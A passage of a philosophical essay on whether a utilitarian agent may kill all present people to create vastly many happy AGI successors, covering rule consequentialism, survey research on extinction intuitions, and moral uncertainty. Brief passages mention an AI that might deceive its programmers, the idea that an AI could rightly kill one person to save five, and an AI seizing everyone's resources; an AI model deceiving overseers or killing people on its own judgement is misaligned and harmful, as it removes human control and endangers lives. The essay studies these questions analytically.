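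In the case as stipulated, the agent can only press the button or leave it alone. But a real agent who could reliably produce a good civilization could probably also find a way to spare the Earth. If he thinks his only options are to kill everyone or give up the whole future, he may not have looked hard enough for a third.

### A dictator who has promised nothing

Knutsson answered Shulman with the example of a totalitarian ruler who dominates the Earth so completely that he can ignore what everyone else wants. The ruler has never committed to non-violence, and he now has the technology to kill and replace everybody. Knutsson asked whether it would be best for the ruler to make that commitment then. He also doubted that people can change their ideology at will. Even if most could, one exception might be enough to kill everyone.

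Shulman thought even this ruler would have practical reasons to hold back. He might be living in a computer simulation that someone built to gather information for dealing with other civilizations, or he might meet aliens. His choice might also be evidence about what rulers on other planets do, including rulers with different values.

Knutsson's paper on world destruction explains how this kind of evidence could matter. The universe is probably very large and may contain many agents who reason much as this one does. If he kills everyone for the sake of his own values, his choice is some evidence that they do the same. Suppose a thousand of them each control a region as valuable as his, and his choice makes him one percentage point more confident that each will destroy what he values. He then gains one region by killing, but should expect to lose ten others.

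An agent who counts only what his act causes will ignore this, because he cannot influence those distant rulers. The argument also works only if the other rulers' values differ from his. If they were all total utilitarians, evidence that they press their buttons would be good news to him.

Knutsson replied to Shulman that such considerations are speculative and may not be strong enough. If new discoveries about the universe undermined them, killing everyone could turn out to be best. It would be strange if the wrongness of killing eight billion people depended on how many tyrants there are in distant galaxies.

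Shulman conceded that if the story rules all this out, and nobody has taken precautions in time, the ruler would commit atrocities. He saw this as a reason for others to keep such people away from power while they still can. Utilitarians could help by visibly refusing to pursue unaccountable power, or by transferring power to people with less radical ideologies. But an AGI project may be hard to police because, as Knutsson points out, it looks much less suspicious than developing a deadly pathogen.

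Sometimes a person has the chance to break a rule only because others expect him to keep it. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction*, an entry in the forum's reference pages, gives the example of a priest who hears confessions. Someone planning a murder will confess only if he expects the priest not to testify. If priests made an exception for murder, murderers would stop confessing, and no priest would ever use the exception. Similarly, people who knew that utilitarians press such buttons would never let a utilitarian near one. This gives utilitarians a good reason to become trustworthy, but it gives an agent who already has the button no reason to refuse, because pressing it will leave nobody alive to distrust him.

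### Rules for people who calculate badly

Nearly all consequentialists think people should not make everyday decisions by calculating consequences. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives several reasons. We often don't know what all our options are, what might follow from them, or how good or likely those results would be. Finding out can take more effort than the answer is worth, as when someone walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy. We also tend to calculate in our own favour. And if we knew other people would rob or attack us whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, we would have to spend much of our time guarding against them. So people usually get better results by sticking to familiar rules against violence, theft and lying.

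Little of this applies when the outcomes are certain. The agent knows his options and what each would lead to, and the stakes would justify any amount of calculation. Fear of people like him may do great harm beforehand, but pressing the button won't make anyone feel less safe afterwards, because nobody will be left.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare built this division between rules and calculation into his theory. According to *Richard Hare*, a profile on utilitarianism.net, he distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, where people follow everyday principles such as not stealing, from a critical level, where they work out what is really best. Hare took what is best to be whatever most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*.

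A person with good intuitive principles would never press the button. But Hare thought people should sometimes switch to critical thinking. The encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism* mentions cases in which everyday principles conflict, and cases so unusual that people have to ask whether those principles apply. A button that trades eight billion lives for 10³⁰ is extremely unusual. By Hare's test, the agent should therefore think critically, and if the preferences of people who don't yet exist count, the successors' preferences will far outweigh everyone else's.

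Knutsson likewise argues that if consequentialists should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this large. He adds that the best dispositions vary from person to person, and that it might be best for at least someone, such as a president or a corporate leader, to be prepared to kill everyone if enough well-being depended on it. A defender of Hare could reply that other people would sense this willingness and become wary, which would make the leader less effective. That is a reason not to become such a person, but it does not give someone who already is one a reason to refuse once they have reached the button.

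### Judging the rule instead of the act

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it, even if breaking those rules this once would do more good. In Hooker's version, these are the rules that would have the greatest expected value if about 90 percent of people in each new generation accepted them.

A rule that let people kill everyone whenever they were convinced it was for the best would be very dangerous, because one mistake could kill everyone. If ten people had such a button, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to press it, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them did. A rule consequentialist can therefore hold that pressing the button is wrong, not just that good people would refuse to press it.

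But this depends on what would happen if nobody pressed the button. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* notes that Hooker allows exceptions when following a rule would cause disaster. If the people alive now would otherwise be the last, someone who accepts the total view could regard the loss of 10³⁰ possible lives as the greatest disaster imaginable. Even a rule that usually led to a pointless massacre might then be worth having for a small chance of success. If humanity would otherwise build AGI carefully, one mistaken press could lose the whole future, so a strict ban looks much better.

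Someone who counts only consequences may also ask why he should follow a rule when he knows that breaking it would be better. Hooker prefers moral theories that fit our convictions about right and wrong while assuming as little as possible, so his reason for following rules need not be that doing so always gives the best results. This position is coherent, but people who hold it no longer judge each act by its own consequences.

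### How much evidence a label needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether anyone can know that a terrible act is for the best. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they seek power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. A person with a brain like that should be very suspicious of the thought that a murder would benefit everyone. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), he compares such thoughts to lottery tickets. Some ticket will win, but that doesn't justify buying one, because you can't tell which. Similarly, it may sometimes be right to murder an innocent person who has helped you, but if you think you have found such a case, "it's far more likely that you've made a mistake".

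The evolutionary story fits a coup better than the button, since this agent seeks no private gain and, if human, would die with everyone else. The lottery comparison is more useful. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who become convinced that killing everyone would be for the best, one is right. This number is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky appeals to history but gives no figures. An agent who is convinced then has a 0.1 percent chance of being right. If humanity would otherwise have a 90 percent chance of an equally good future, he needs to be at least 90 percent sure that the button will work. To become that sure, he needs further evidence that is about 9,000 times as likely to appear if he is right as if he is wrong.

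The label on the button doesn't provide this. Neither does an argument he can't fault or a strong feeling of certainty, because the other 999 people could have had those too. He could study the design and test parts of it, but he can't test the whole thing without killing everyone.

Ordinary doubt gives a total utilitarian much less reason to refuse if the alternative is an empty universe. To him, a one in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10³⁰ happy people is worth ten billion lives, which is more than the number he would kill. He would have more reason to worry that the button might create a vast population in misery. If that seems just as likely as a vast happy population, the two possibilities cancel out, and the deaths of everyone alive today give him a reason to refuse.

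Yudkowsky considers the objection that people could include their own unreliability in the calculation, but he doubts that this second calculation would be more trustworthy. He also notices that when people revise their ethics, they always seem to become more lenient. He prefers a rule that takes effect automatically, and he imagines a half-built AI that shuts itself down if it ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers.

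But he is reluctant to make such rules absolute. In *Ethical Injunctions*, he describes how saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry in the Second World War to destroy a shipment of heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman had discovered them on board and agreed to keep quiet because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. They did not warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it".

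He also admits that doubt about human judgement does not fully answer cases like the certain one. He imagines telling a philosopher that no human could really know that murdering one person would save five, but says this seems to him like a dodge. He thinks it could be right for an AI to kill one person to save five if it was not prone to being corrupted by power. So his argument is a good reason to distrust any real person who claims to know that the button works, but it gives the agent no reason to refuse if they really do know it, as the certain case assumes.

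### Giving way to ever larger populations

The successors might one day find a similar button, and by the agent's reasoning they should press it and let a still larger population replace them. If this kept happening, nobody might ever enjoy the promised happiness, which is also the worry about the obedient AI that takes everyone's resources.

The series must end in a finite universe, but it could still be long. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the matter and energy within reach could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. If that is the limit and each population is ten times the size of the last, there is room for 48 replacements. If each population instead had to outnumber the last by the same factor as the agent's successors outnumber us, there would be room for only two, including the one the agent causes. No larger population can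 replace the final one, so its members live out their lives. In the tenfold series, they are 90 percent of everyone involved.

This is less reassuring if small improvements are enough to justify replacement, as they are for a traditional utilitarian. If each population is only 1 percent larger than the last, there could be about 11,000 replacements, as long as each population dies before using much of the available energy. About 99 percent of the people in the series would then die to make room for others.

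A total utilitarian would still have no reason to want such a series, because he counts only the well-being that people actually have, and lives cut short after a few days contribute very little. If he could foresee the whole series, he would try to skip to the final population, or let earlier ones live for as long as the delay was worth it.

The problem is worse in a universe without limits. If waiting longer always made a larger population possible, any time people stopped waiting would be too soon, but waiting forever would be worst of all. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks we must always do what is best, but it gives the agent no particular reason to stop at eight billion people instead of 10³⁰.

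### The right act and the right person

*Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* mentions a judicial official with the best character a consequentialist could want. That character may leave him unable to cause an innocent person's death, even in the rare case where doing so would be best overall. If we judge acts only by their consequences, his refusal is wrong, although it is good that he is the kind of person who would refuse. A traditional utilitarian could say the same of someone who can't bring himself to press the button.

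Shulman's case for self-binding and Hare's case for good intuitive principles are mainly reasons to be like this official, and they don't show that pressing would be wrong. But pressing may well be wrong, even for someone who counts only consequences, if the button might not work or if the agent could get nearly the same future without killing everyone. Both are real possibilities outside the thought experiment, but the certain case rules them out.

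Before anyone has a button, a utilitarian doesn't know whether the first one will belong to him, to a fanatic whose values he hates, or to someone who is mistaken about what it does, so he has good reason to support safeguards that would stop any of them from pressing it, including himself. If he is later alone with a button he knows will work, he no longer has that reason, and utilitarianism requires him to press unless he has already made a commitment he can't undo.

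## What people's reactions to such cases show

Many people would rather reject utilitarianism than accept that an agent alone with a working button must press it. Smart's objection to Popper relied on a similar reaction to a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone. Such arguments are only as good as the reactions they start from. These reactions might reflect something true about killing, or they might come from difficulty in grasping large numbers.

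Psychologists have studied parts of this reaction. Participants in the surveys described here said how bad extinction would be, whether extra happy people improve the world, and whether doing harm is worse than letting it happen. They did not judge an agent who kills everyone and replaces them, or choose between humans and AI successors.

### How bad people think extinction is

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference in badness was greater between the second and third than between the first and second, because only the third destroys humanity's whole future, but he expected most people to disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) presented a version of this comparison, in which the middle outcome killed 80 percent of people,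 to 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater. The table gives the share who chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read about | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills people | 23% | 19% |
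| A catastrophe that kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe that makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Deaths, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Deaths, with a utopian future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Among 196 Oxford students, the share rose from 37 percent without mention of the future to 77 percent with the utopia. Among another 71 people, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, it was already 86 percent without the utopia.

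Parfit's prediction was right, but the last row supports pressing the button more than one might expect. The first gap, between no catastrophe and the middle outcome, is the deaths of 80 percent of people. The second gap, between the middle outcome and extinction, is the deaths of the remaining 20 percent and the loss of the future. If all deaths count equally, anyone who finds the second gap larger must think losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60 percent of humanity, which today would be 4.8 billion people.

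That still falls short of the eight billion deaths the button would cause. The utopia was also a human one, and participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, whereas an AGI might preserve them. No one in the story killed people to obtain the utopia, so participants were judging outcomes and not an act.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66 to 70 percent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, while 21 to 27 percent thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The button causes no pain, and successors might build on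 human progress, so these answers may overstate how bad the same people would find replacement. They may also understate it, since the question did not mention anyone causing the extinction.

### Whether extra happy people improve the world

Moral philosophers generally find Narveson's view that making happy people is morally neutral intuitive, but most participants in psychological studies do not seem to share it. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people who were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants then rated the effect of adding one person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). An extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and an extremely unhappy one 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. In a second experiment, with 369 participants, adding a happy person scored 5.64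 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already held ten billion people.

These results count against the procreation asymmetry as a description of what most people think, though we can't infer from an average above 4 how many people hold each view. In an evaluation published by The Unjournal, Stijn Bruers expressed only weak confidence in the result. He expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. For example, a participant who favours adding one happy person to a world might be indifferent to it if the alternative were helping someone already there. Defenders of person-affecting views who deny the independence of irrelevant alternatives say that value itself also depends on the available options.

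People also become less enthusiastic about adding new people as the population grows. In a third experiment, 789 participants compared civilizations that differed only in size and would never run short of room or resources. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million. If these preferences were a reliable guide to value, 10³⁰ successors would be far too many, and one of the main reasons for pressing the button would disappear. But their reliability is doubtful, because the median ideal size for a civilization of *unhappy* people was 100, when one would expect zero.

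Even people who value new happy lives may refuse to harm anyone for their sake. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman that suggests this. In one version, the 14 participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. When asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said that no number would be enough. Fourteen people are far too few to show what most people think, but their refusal resembles limited aggregation, with an even smaller harm on one side. If no amount of pleasure for others can justify a minute of one person's pain, it is hard to see how it could justify eight billion deaths.

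### Acting and standing by

People tend to judge harm more leniently when someone allows it than when someone does it. Psychologists call this omission bias, but philosophers dispute whether it is a bias, because the distinction between doing and allowing may matter morally. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 67 percent of people judging a harmful act would rate it worse than the average rating of the matching omission, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

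An effect of this size could change a close decision, but it seems too small to explain horror at killing everyone. An agent who suspects he has omission bias can imagine the version in which the AGI is already running and he can switch it off. If leaving it running seems nearly as horrifying as starting it, his horror does not come mainly from a preference for inaction.

Philosophers' answers to trolley cases also suggest that the number of lives isn't all that matters. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 63 percent of those who answered the trolley question favoured turning the trolley away from five people and towards one, and 13 percent opposed it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge; 22 percent favoured pushing him, and 56 percent opposed it. Acting saves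 five people and kills one in both cases, so many of these philosophers must think that something besides the number of deaths matters.

Neither case is very close to the button, because the five people are already alive and in danger. The survey also doesn't measure how many philosophers think the agent *may* push. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the footbridge question was "what ought one do?", which gives no obvious way to answer that pushing is permitted but not required.

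In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people chosen to represent the US population and to four AI language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. The models also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. The answers of 474 more people stayed fairly stable under such rewordings.

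The two biases appeared in a version of the Llama model trained to be a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. Maier thinks they came from training models to behave in ways that companies and users approve of. If so, rewarding models for what people approve of, rather than for moral accuracy, can produce a strong preference for inaction. People also learn morality partly from what others approve of, which gives us some reason to be suspicious of our own preference for inaction. But we learn to value other people's happiness in the same way, so this suspicion applies to both sides of the argument about the button.

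The models' own verdicts are poor evidence about the button, because they can differ greatly between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers to 1,000 requests for advice on each dilemma. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, recommended it 40 percent of the time. Much more capable models have since replaced both.

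### Reasons to distrust the reaction

Nobody can picture 10³⁰ people. In a study that Caviola and colleagues cite, participants were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent, but it fell to 9.5 percent among participants who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million people. Thinking first about a much smaller disaster apparently helped them notice how large extinction would be.

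Insensitivity to numbers can't fully explain why people refuse to press the button, because it affects how they think about the victims as well as the successors. If our concern rises by one unit each time the number of people grows tenfold, eight billion deaths get about 10 units and 10³⁰ new lives get 30, so the successors still count for three times as much. The explanation also has to assume that people give a death more weight than a new life, or that they object to killing. The reaction also seems to persist when the numbers are small. Hardly anyone would say that Thomson's surgeon may kill his visitor to create five happy babies.

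Wording affects moral judgements too. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on describing the same facts in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was half a standard deviation, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. An effect of that size would change some undecided people's minds about the button, but probably not the minds of many who found it monstrous.

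Participants in Schubert and colleagues' study could have worked out for themselves everything in the reminder, yet it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Either those who didn't see the reminder had not thought about the future, or those who did had guessed what the researchers wanted them to consider. In both cases, a first reaction to extinction is a poor guide to what someone would think after reflection. The utopia condition, by contrast, added new information about what humanity would lose, so people had good reason to change their answers.

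Another of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, with 482 participants, found a more worrying inconsistency. When asked in general terms, participants tended to say that adding unhappy people was bad even if the added people were less unhappy than those already there. But when they compared two specific populations, they tended to prefer 1,000 people in extreme misery plus 1,000 others in slightly less misery to the first 1,000 alone. They apparently did so because the average was slightly better, though few people would defend that preference on reflection.

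A defender of the total view can also point out that instructions to think carefully moved answers towards it. Participants compared happy populations on a scale from 1, which favoured the higher average, to 7, which favoured the higher total. The average rating was 3.33 among those told to follow their intuition and 3.91 among those told to reflect. The shift was modest, and even the reflective group did not favour the total overall. Instructions to think hard may also encourage people to do arithmetic, which would favour the total view whether or not it is correct.

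People may also react to a different case from the one they read about. In one of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, 159 of 622 recruits did not understand that someone at level zero on the happiness scale feels neither good nor bad, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. In the experiment on population size, several participants worried about overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants assumed that extinction would involve great suffering, although the question did not mention any.

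People may disbelieve the stipulations of the button case in the same way. Someone told that the successors are conscious and happy and that the machine is sure to work may still picture a deluded man releasing an unfeeling machine that destroys everything. Horror at that man is weak evidence about the case in which all the stipulations are true. A survey could check for this by asking participants afterwards how likely they thought the button was to work and whether they had pictured the successors as conscious.

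### Reasons to trust it

The distinctions behind the reaction also appear in judgements about very different cases. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) tested twelve offences, including some involving food, sex, property and group loyalty. Participants judged omissions less wrong than acts for all twelve. When they had to choose which of two offences was worse, they also judged harm as a side effect more leniently than harm as a means in all twelve. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports this influence in Eastern, Southern and Western countries.

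This consistency makes it unlikely that the judgements are noise or the product of one badly worded story. It does not show that they are correct, since nearly everyone also sees the same optical illusions. But we can detect an optical illusion by measuring the lines with a ruler, and we have no comparable way to check whether killing is worse than letting die.

Anyone who dismisses the reaction to the button has to start from something else, and the alternatives also rest on intuitions. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a conflict between utilitarianism and our intuitions shows a fault in the theory or in the intuitions. They also note that utilitarianism, as an abstract ideal, "may even sound like simple common sense", but that appeal is itself an intuition. The case for creating happy people also rests on reactions to imaginary situations, such as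 Adelstein's two buttons. If such reactions are not evidence, the agent has no good reason to think the successors are worth creating.

Most moral philosophers adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium. A utilitarian can use this method and still reject the intuition that pressing the button is wrong, but he needs a reason to think it less reliable than the intuitions he keeps. One such reason is people's insensitivity to large numbers, which casts more doubt on the belief that no number of successors could justify killing everyone than on the belief that killing is wrong in ordinary cases, where people can easily grasp how many lives are involved.

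People's reactions to such cases are better evidence that a constraint against killing exists than that it is absolute. They also give some support to the view that creating a life counts for less than saving one, since many people who would turn a trolley onto one person to save five strangers would presumably refuse to do so to create five. But they are weak evidence about whether a created life is worth a thousandth of a saved one or nothing, and on some threshold views that difference determines whether the agent may press the button.

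A stricter test would count only intuitions that almost everyone shares. The judgement against pushing in the footbridge case would fail this test, since 22 percent of philosophers favoured pushing. The judgement that nobody may kill everyone alive to make room for happier beings might pass, but a survey would be needed to find out. Even if it passed, a utilitarian could reply that widely shared intuitions can be wrong, since nearly everyone once accepted slavery.

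### What a survey cannot settle

Surveys can show what people believe and which details change their minds, but not whether they are right. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, their article on the PhilPapers results, Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' opinions might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they don't claim that it does.

Surveys about the button are also limited to people it would kill, because the successors cannot be asked. If everyone surveyed opposed pressing it, the result would show that the agent was about to kill people who had said no, even if it were no evidence about which outcome was better. A total utilitarian might dismiss the result because the respondents have an interest in staying alive. But that interest is a normal reason for refusing to be killed, and a doctor does not ignore a patient's refusal of surgery because the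 patient is biased.

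## How to decide without knowing which moral theory is right

An agent who is unsure whether the total view is correct or whether a constraint forbids killing everyone can't compromise between the two. Someone who can't tell which of two charities is better can give half his money to each, but this agent must either press the button or not. Pressing a weaker button that killed only four billion people would still be mass murder to anyone who believes in the constraint. Leaving the choice to chance wouldn't be acceptable on both views either. If the agent pressed with a probability of 1 percent, he would cause 80 million expected deaths and still give up 99 percent of the expected new lives.

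Some philosophers deny that an agent needs a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. On their view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, what he ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever he believes about them. Elizabeth Harman argues that if it depended on his moral beliefs instead, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing. She may be right that a sincere belief in the total view would not excuse killing everyone, but that doesn't help an agent decide which theory to act on.

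### One example and five rules

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the total view is correct and that he must do whatever is best on it. He gives the other 99 percent to threshold deontology, with the earlier threshold of 1,000 lives saved for each person killed and no weight for new lives. Pressing the button kills eight billion people and creates 10¹⁶, so on the total view it gains about 10¹⁶ lives. On threshold deontology, pressing is as wrong as letting 8 × 10¹² people die.

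| Rule | For pressing | Against pressing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most probable theory | 1% | 99% | Do not press |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | 1% | 99% | Do not press |
| Weigh what is at stake by probability | 10¹⁴ lives | 7.9 × 10¹² lives | Press |
| Give each theory equal influence, then weigh | 0.01 | 0.99 | Do not press |
| Let delegates for each theory bargain and vote | 1 vote | 99 votes | Do not press |

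The simplest rule is to act on the most probable theory, but the result depends on how the agent counts theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone who is 90 percent sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it. Each version gets 9 percent, so if he gives the other 10 percent to egoism, egoism is his most probable theory. Similarly, if the agent at the button divided his 99 percent credence in threshold deontology equally among 200 versions that differed only in where they put the threshold, each would get about half a percent. The total view would then be his most probable theory, and the rule would require him to press.

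Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this, because all 200 versions forbid pressing. But neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. Under either rule, an agent who was 51 percent sure of the total view would have to press, however terrible he thought the killing would be if the constraint were real. Seventeenth-century Jansenist theologians held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, but that doesn't help here, because refusing to press also has a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

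Weighing by probability takes account of the stakes. Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by 1 percent gives 10¹⁴, while multiplying 8 × 10¹² by 99 percent gives about 7.9 × 10¹². The first figure is almost 13 times the second, so this method favors pressing even though the agent is 99 percent sure that it would be the worst crime in history. It would still favor pressing if he gave the total view only one chance in 1,000.

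MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend choosing the option with the highest expected moral value when we can compare the stakes across theories. People already reason this way about ordinary risks. They lock their bicycles even though a thief probably won't come by that day, because turning a key is a small inconvenience compared with losing a bicycle. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, adds that when we think of each decision as part of a long series, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time.

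That argument is weaker for the button. Bad luck with bicycle thieves tends to even out over the years, but if the total view is false, relying on it repeatedly won't even out the error, because it is false every time. Pressing the button also kills everyone alive, so they can make no further decisions.

### Putting two theories on one scale

The calculation treats a saved life as a unit that both theories share. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that the choice of unit can change which option comes out better. Population A has four people with an average well-being of 50, for a total of 200, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25, for a total of 400. An agent who gives equal credence to the total and average views might calculate that B is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, and so better overall. But multiplying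 all the average view's numbers by a million doesn't change how it ranks populations, and A then comes out far better overall.

In the button example, multiplying the deontologist's numbers by 13 is enough to reverse the verdict. With 10³⁰ successors, they would have to be multiplied by more than 10¹⁵.

One way to put two moral theories on a common scale is to find a case where they agree about how much is at stake. The total utilitarian and the deontologist may agree on how important it is to save a drowning stranger when nobody has to be killed to do it. But this method can give inconsistent answers even for two closely related theories. MacAskill and his co-authors compare utilitarianism with a version of prioritarianism that counts the square root of each person's well-being. Suppose well-being is just years lived, and a drug gives a dying person nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the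 gain is 9 under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism (√25 − √16). For a 64-year-old, it is 9 under utilitarianism and about 0.54 under prioritarianism. If we assume that the theories agree about the value of saving a life, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units when we save the 16-year-old and about 17 when we save the 64-year-old.

Ted Lockhart's solution is to give the theories equal influence. In each decision, each theory's best option gets the same score, say 1, and each theory's worst option gets the same lower score, say 0. If the theory that favors pressing has a probability of 1%, pressing has an expected score of 0.01 and refusing has 0.99. With only two options, the one that is better on the more probable theory always scores higher, so the size of the future population makes no difference.

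Lockhart's rule protects present people by discarding information about the stakes. It gives a theory on which little is at stake in a decision as much influence as one on which everything is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. They think equal influence makes sense only when there is no fact about how two theories compare. Even then, they would equalize the variance of each theory's scores (how widely they are spread) instead of the distance between best and worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doing this over all possible options requires deciding how much each option counts, and it isn't obvious that there is a non-arbitrary way to do so.

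### If killing is infinitely wrong

An agent might also give some credence to an absolute constraint against killing. The most natural way to include this in the calculation is to treat killing as infinitely wrong. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the constraint exists then outweighs any finite number of successors, so the agent must not press the button.

But he must also not drive if staying at home would lower the risk of killing someone. Now suppose he also gives one chance in a trillion to a theory on which refusing to create the successors is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, and the rule can't choose between them. MacAskill and colleagues think this will happen with every real decision, because no theory of this kind deserves a probability of exactly zero. They add that infinite values cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about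 facts, such as whether there is an infinitely good heaven.

They also suggest that the theories might agree about how wrong it is to break the constraint instead of about how good it is to save a life. The absolutist would then regard killing as finitely wrong and saving lives as infinitely less important. Suppose the total view and the absolutist agree that eight billion killings count as 8 × 10⁹ against pressing the button. The total view still adds 10¹⁶ in favor for the new lives. Even with 99 percent credence in absolutism, the total view contributes about 10¹⁴ in favor of pressing, while absolutism contributes about 7.9 × 10⁹ against. With the same credences, the two theories can therefore forbid pressing however many lives it would create, or require it, depending on whether we assume they agree about the value of saving a life or the wrongness of breaking the constraint.

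Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* offers absolutists a rule that doesn't require measuring how wrong anything is. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket is better because, for any sum, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and it is more likely to pay $2. Tarsney applies this idea, called stochastic dominance, to moral reasons. In the simplest case, if one option is certainly permissible, an agent shouldn't choose another that has at least a 50 percent chance of breaking an absolute constraint. So an agent who is sure he may refuse to press the button, and at least 50 percent sure that pressing it would break such a constraint, must refuse. If he is only 20 percent sure, this argument doesn't rule out pressing.

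### Uncertainty about population theories

Someone who cares only about outcomes may still be unsure how to compare populations. Greaves and Ord show that weighting each view by its probability then increasingly favours the total view as the number of people grows, as long as that view gets any credence. This happens because the stakes on the total view keep rising with every additional person, while those on the average and person-affecting views stay within a limit.

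In one example, humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice uses up as much well-being as seven million lives contain, but it adds 700 million expected future lives. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the sacrifice is worth making if the total view gets slightly more than 1 percent as much credence as the person-affecting one. In another example, people make sacrifices to settle 100,000 planets, and the same ratio is 100 million to one.

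With 10¹⁶ successors, the gain from pressing the button is about 1.25 million times the loss. If no constraint applied, a one-in-a-million chance that the total view is correct would therefore outweigh near certainty in a person-affecting view.

Critical-level views can resist this, because their stakes also rise without limit. Greaves and Ord point out that dividing credence among several such views works like accepting a single view with an averaged critical level. The total view counts as having a critical level of zero. In the earlier example, the successors lived at level 50 and the critical level was 60. Each successor adds 50 on the total view and subtracts 10 on the critical-level view, so pressing comes out worse if the agent is more than five times as confident in the critical level of 60 as in the total view.

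These results don't cover theories on which some populations are incomparable, and many defenders of Narveson's slogan hold such theories. The results also concern only which outcomes are better, not whether an agent may kill to bring one about.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed an idea he had been developing with Toby Ord: making the decision as if by a parliament, where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the theory is to be correct. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain before they vote. They believe a lottery will give each option a chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority.

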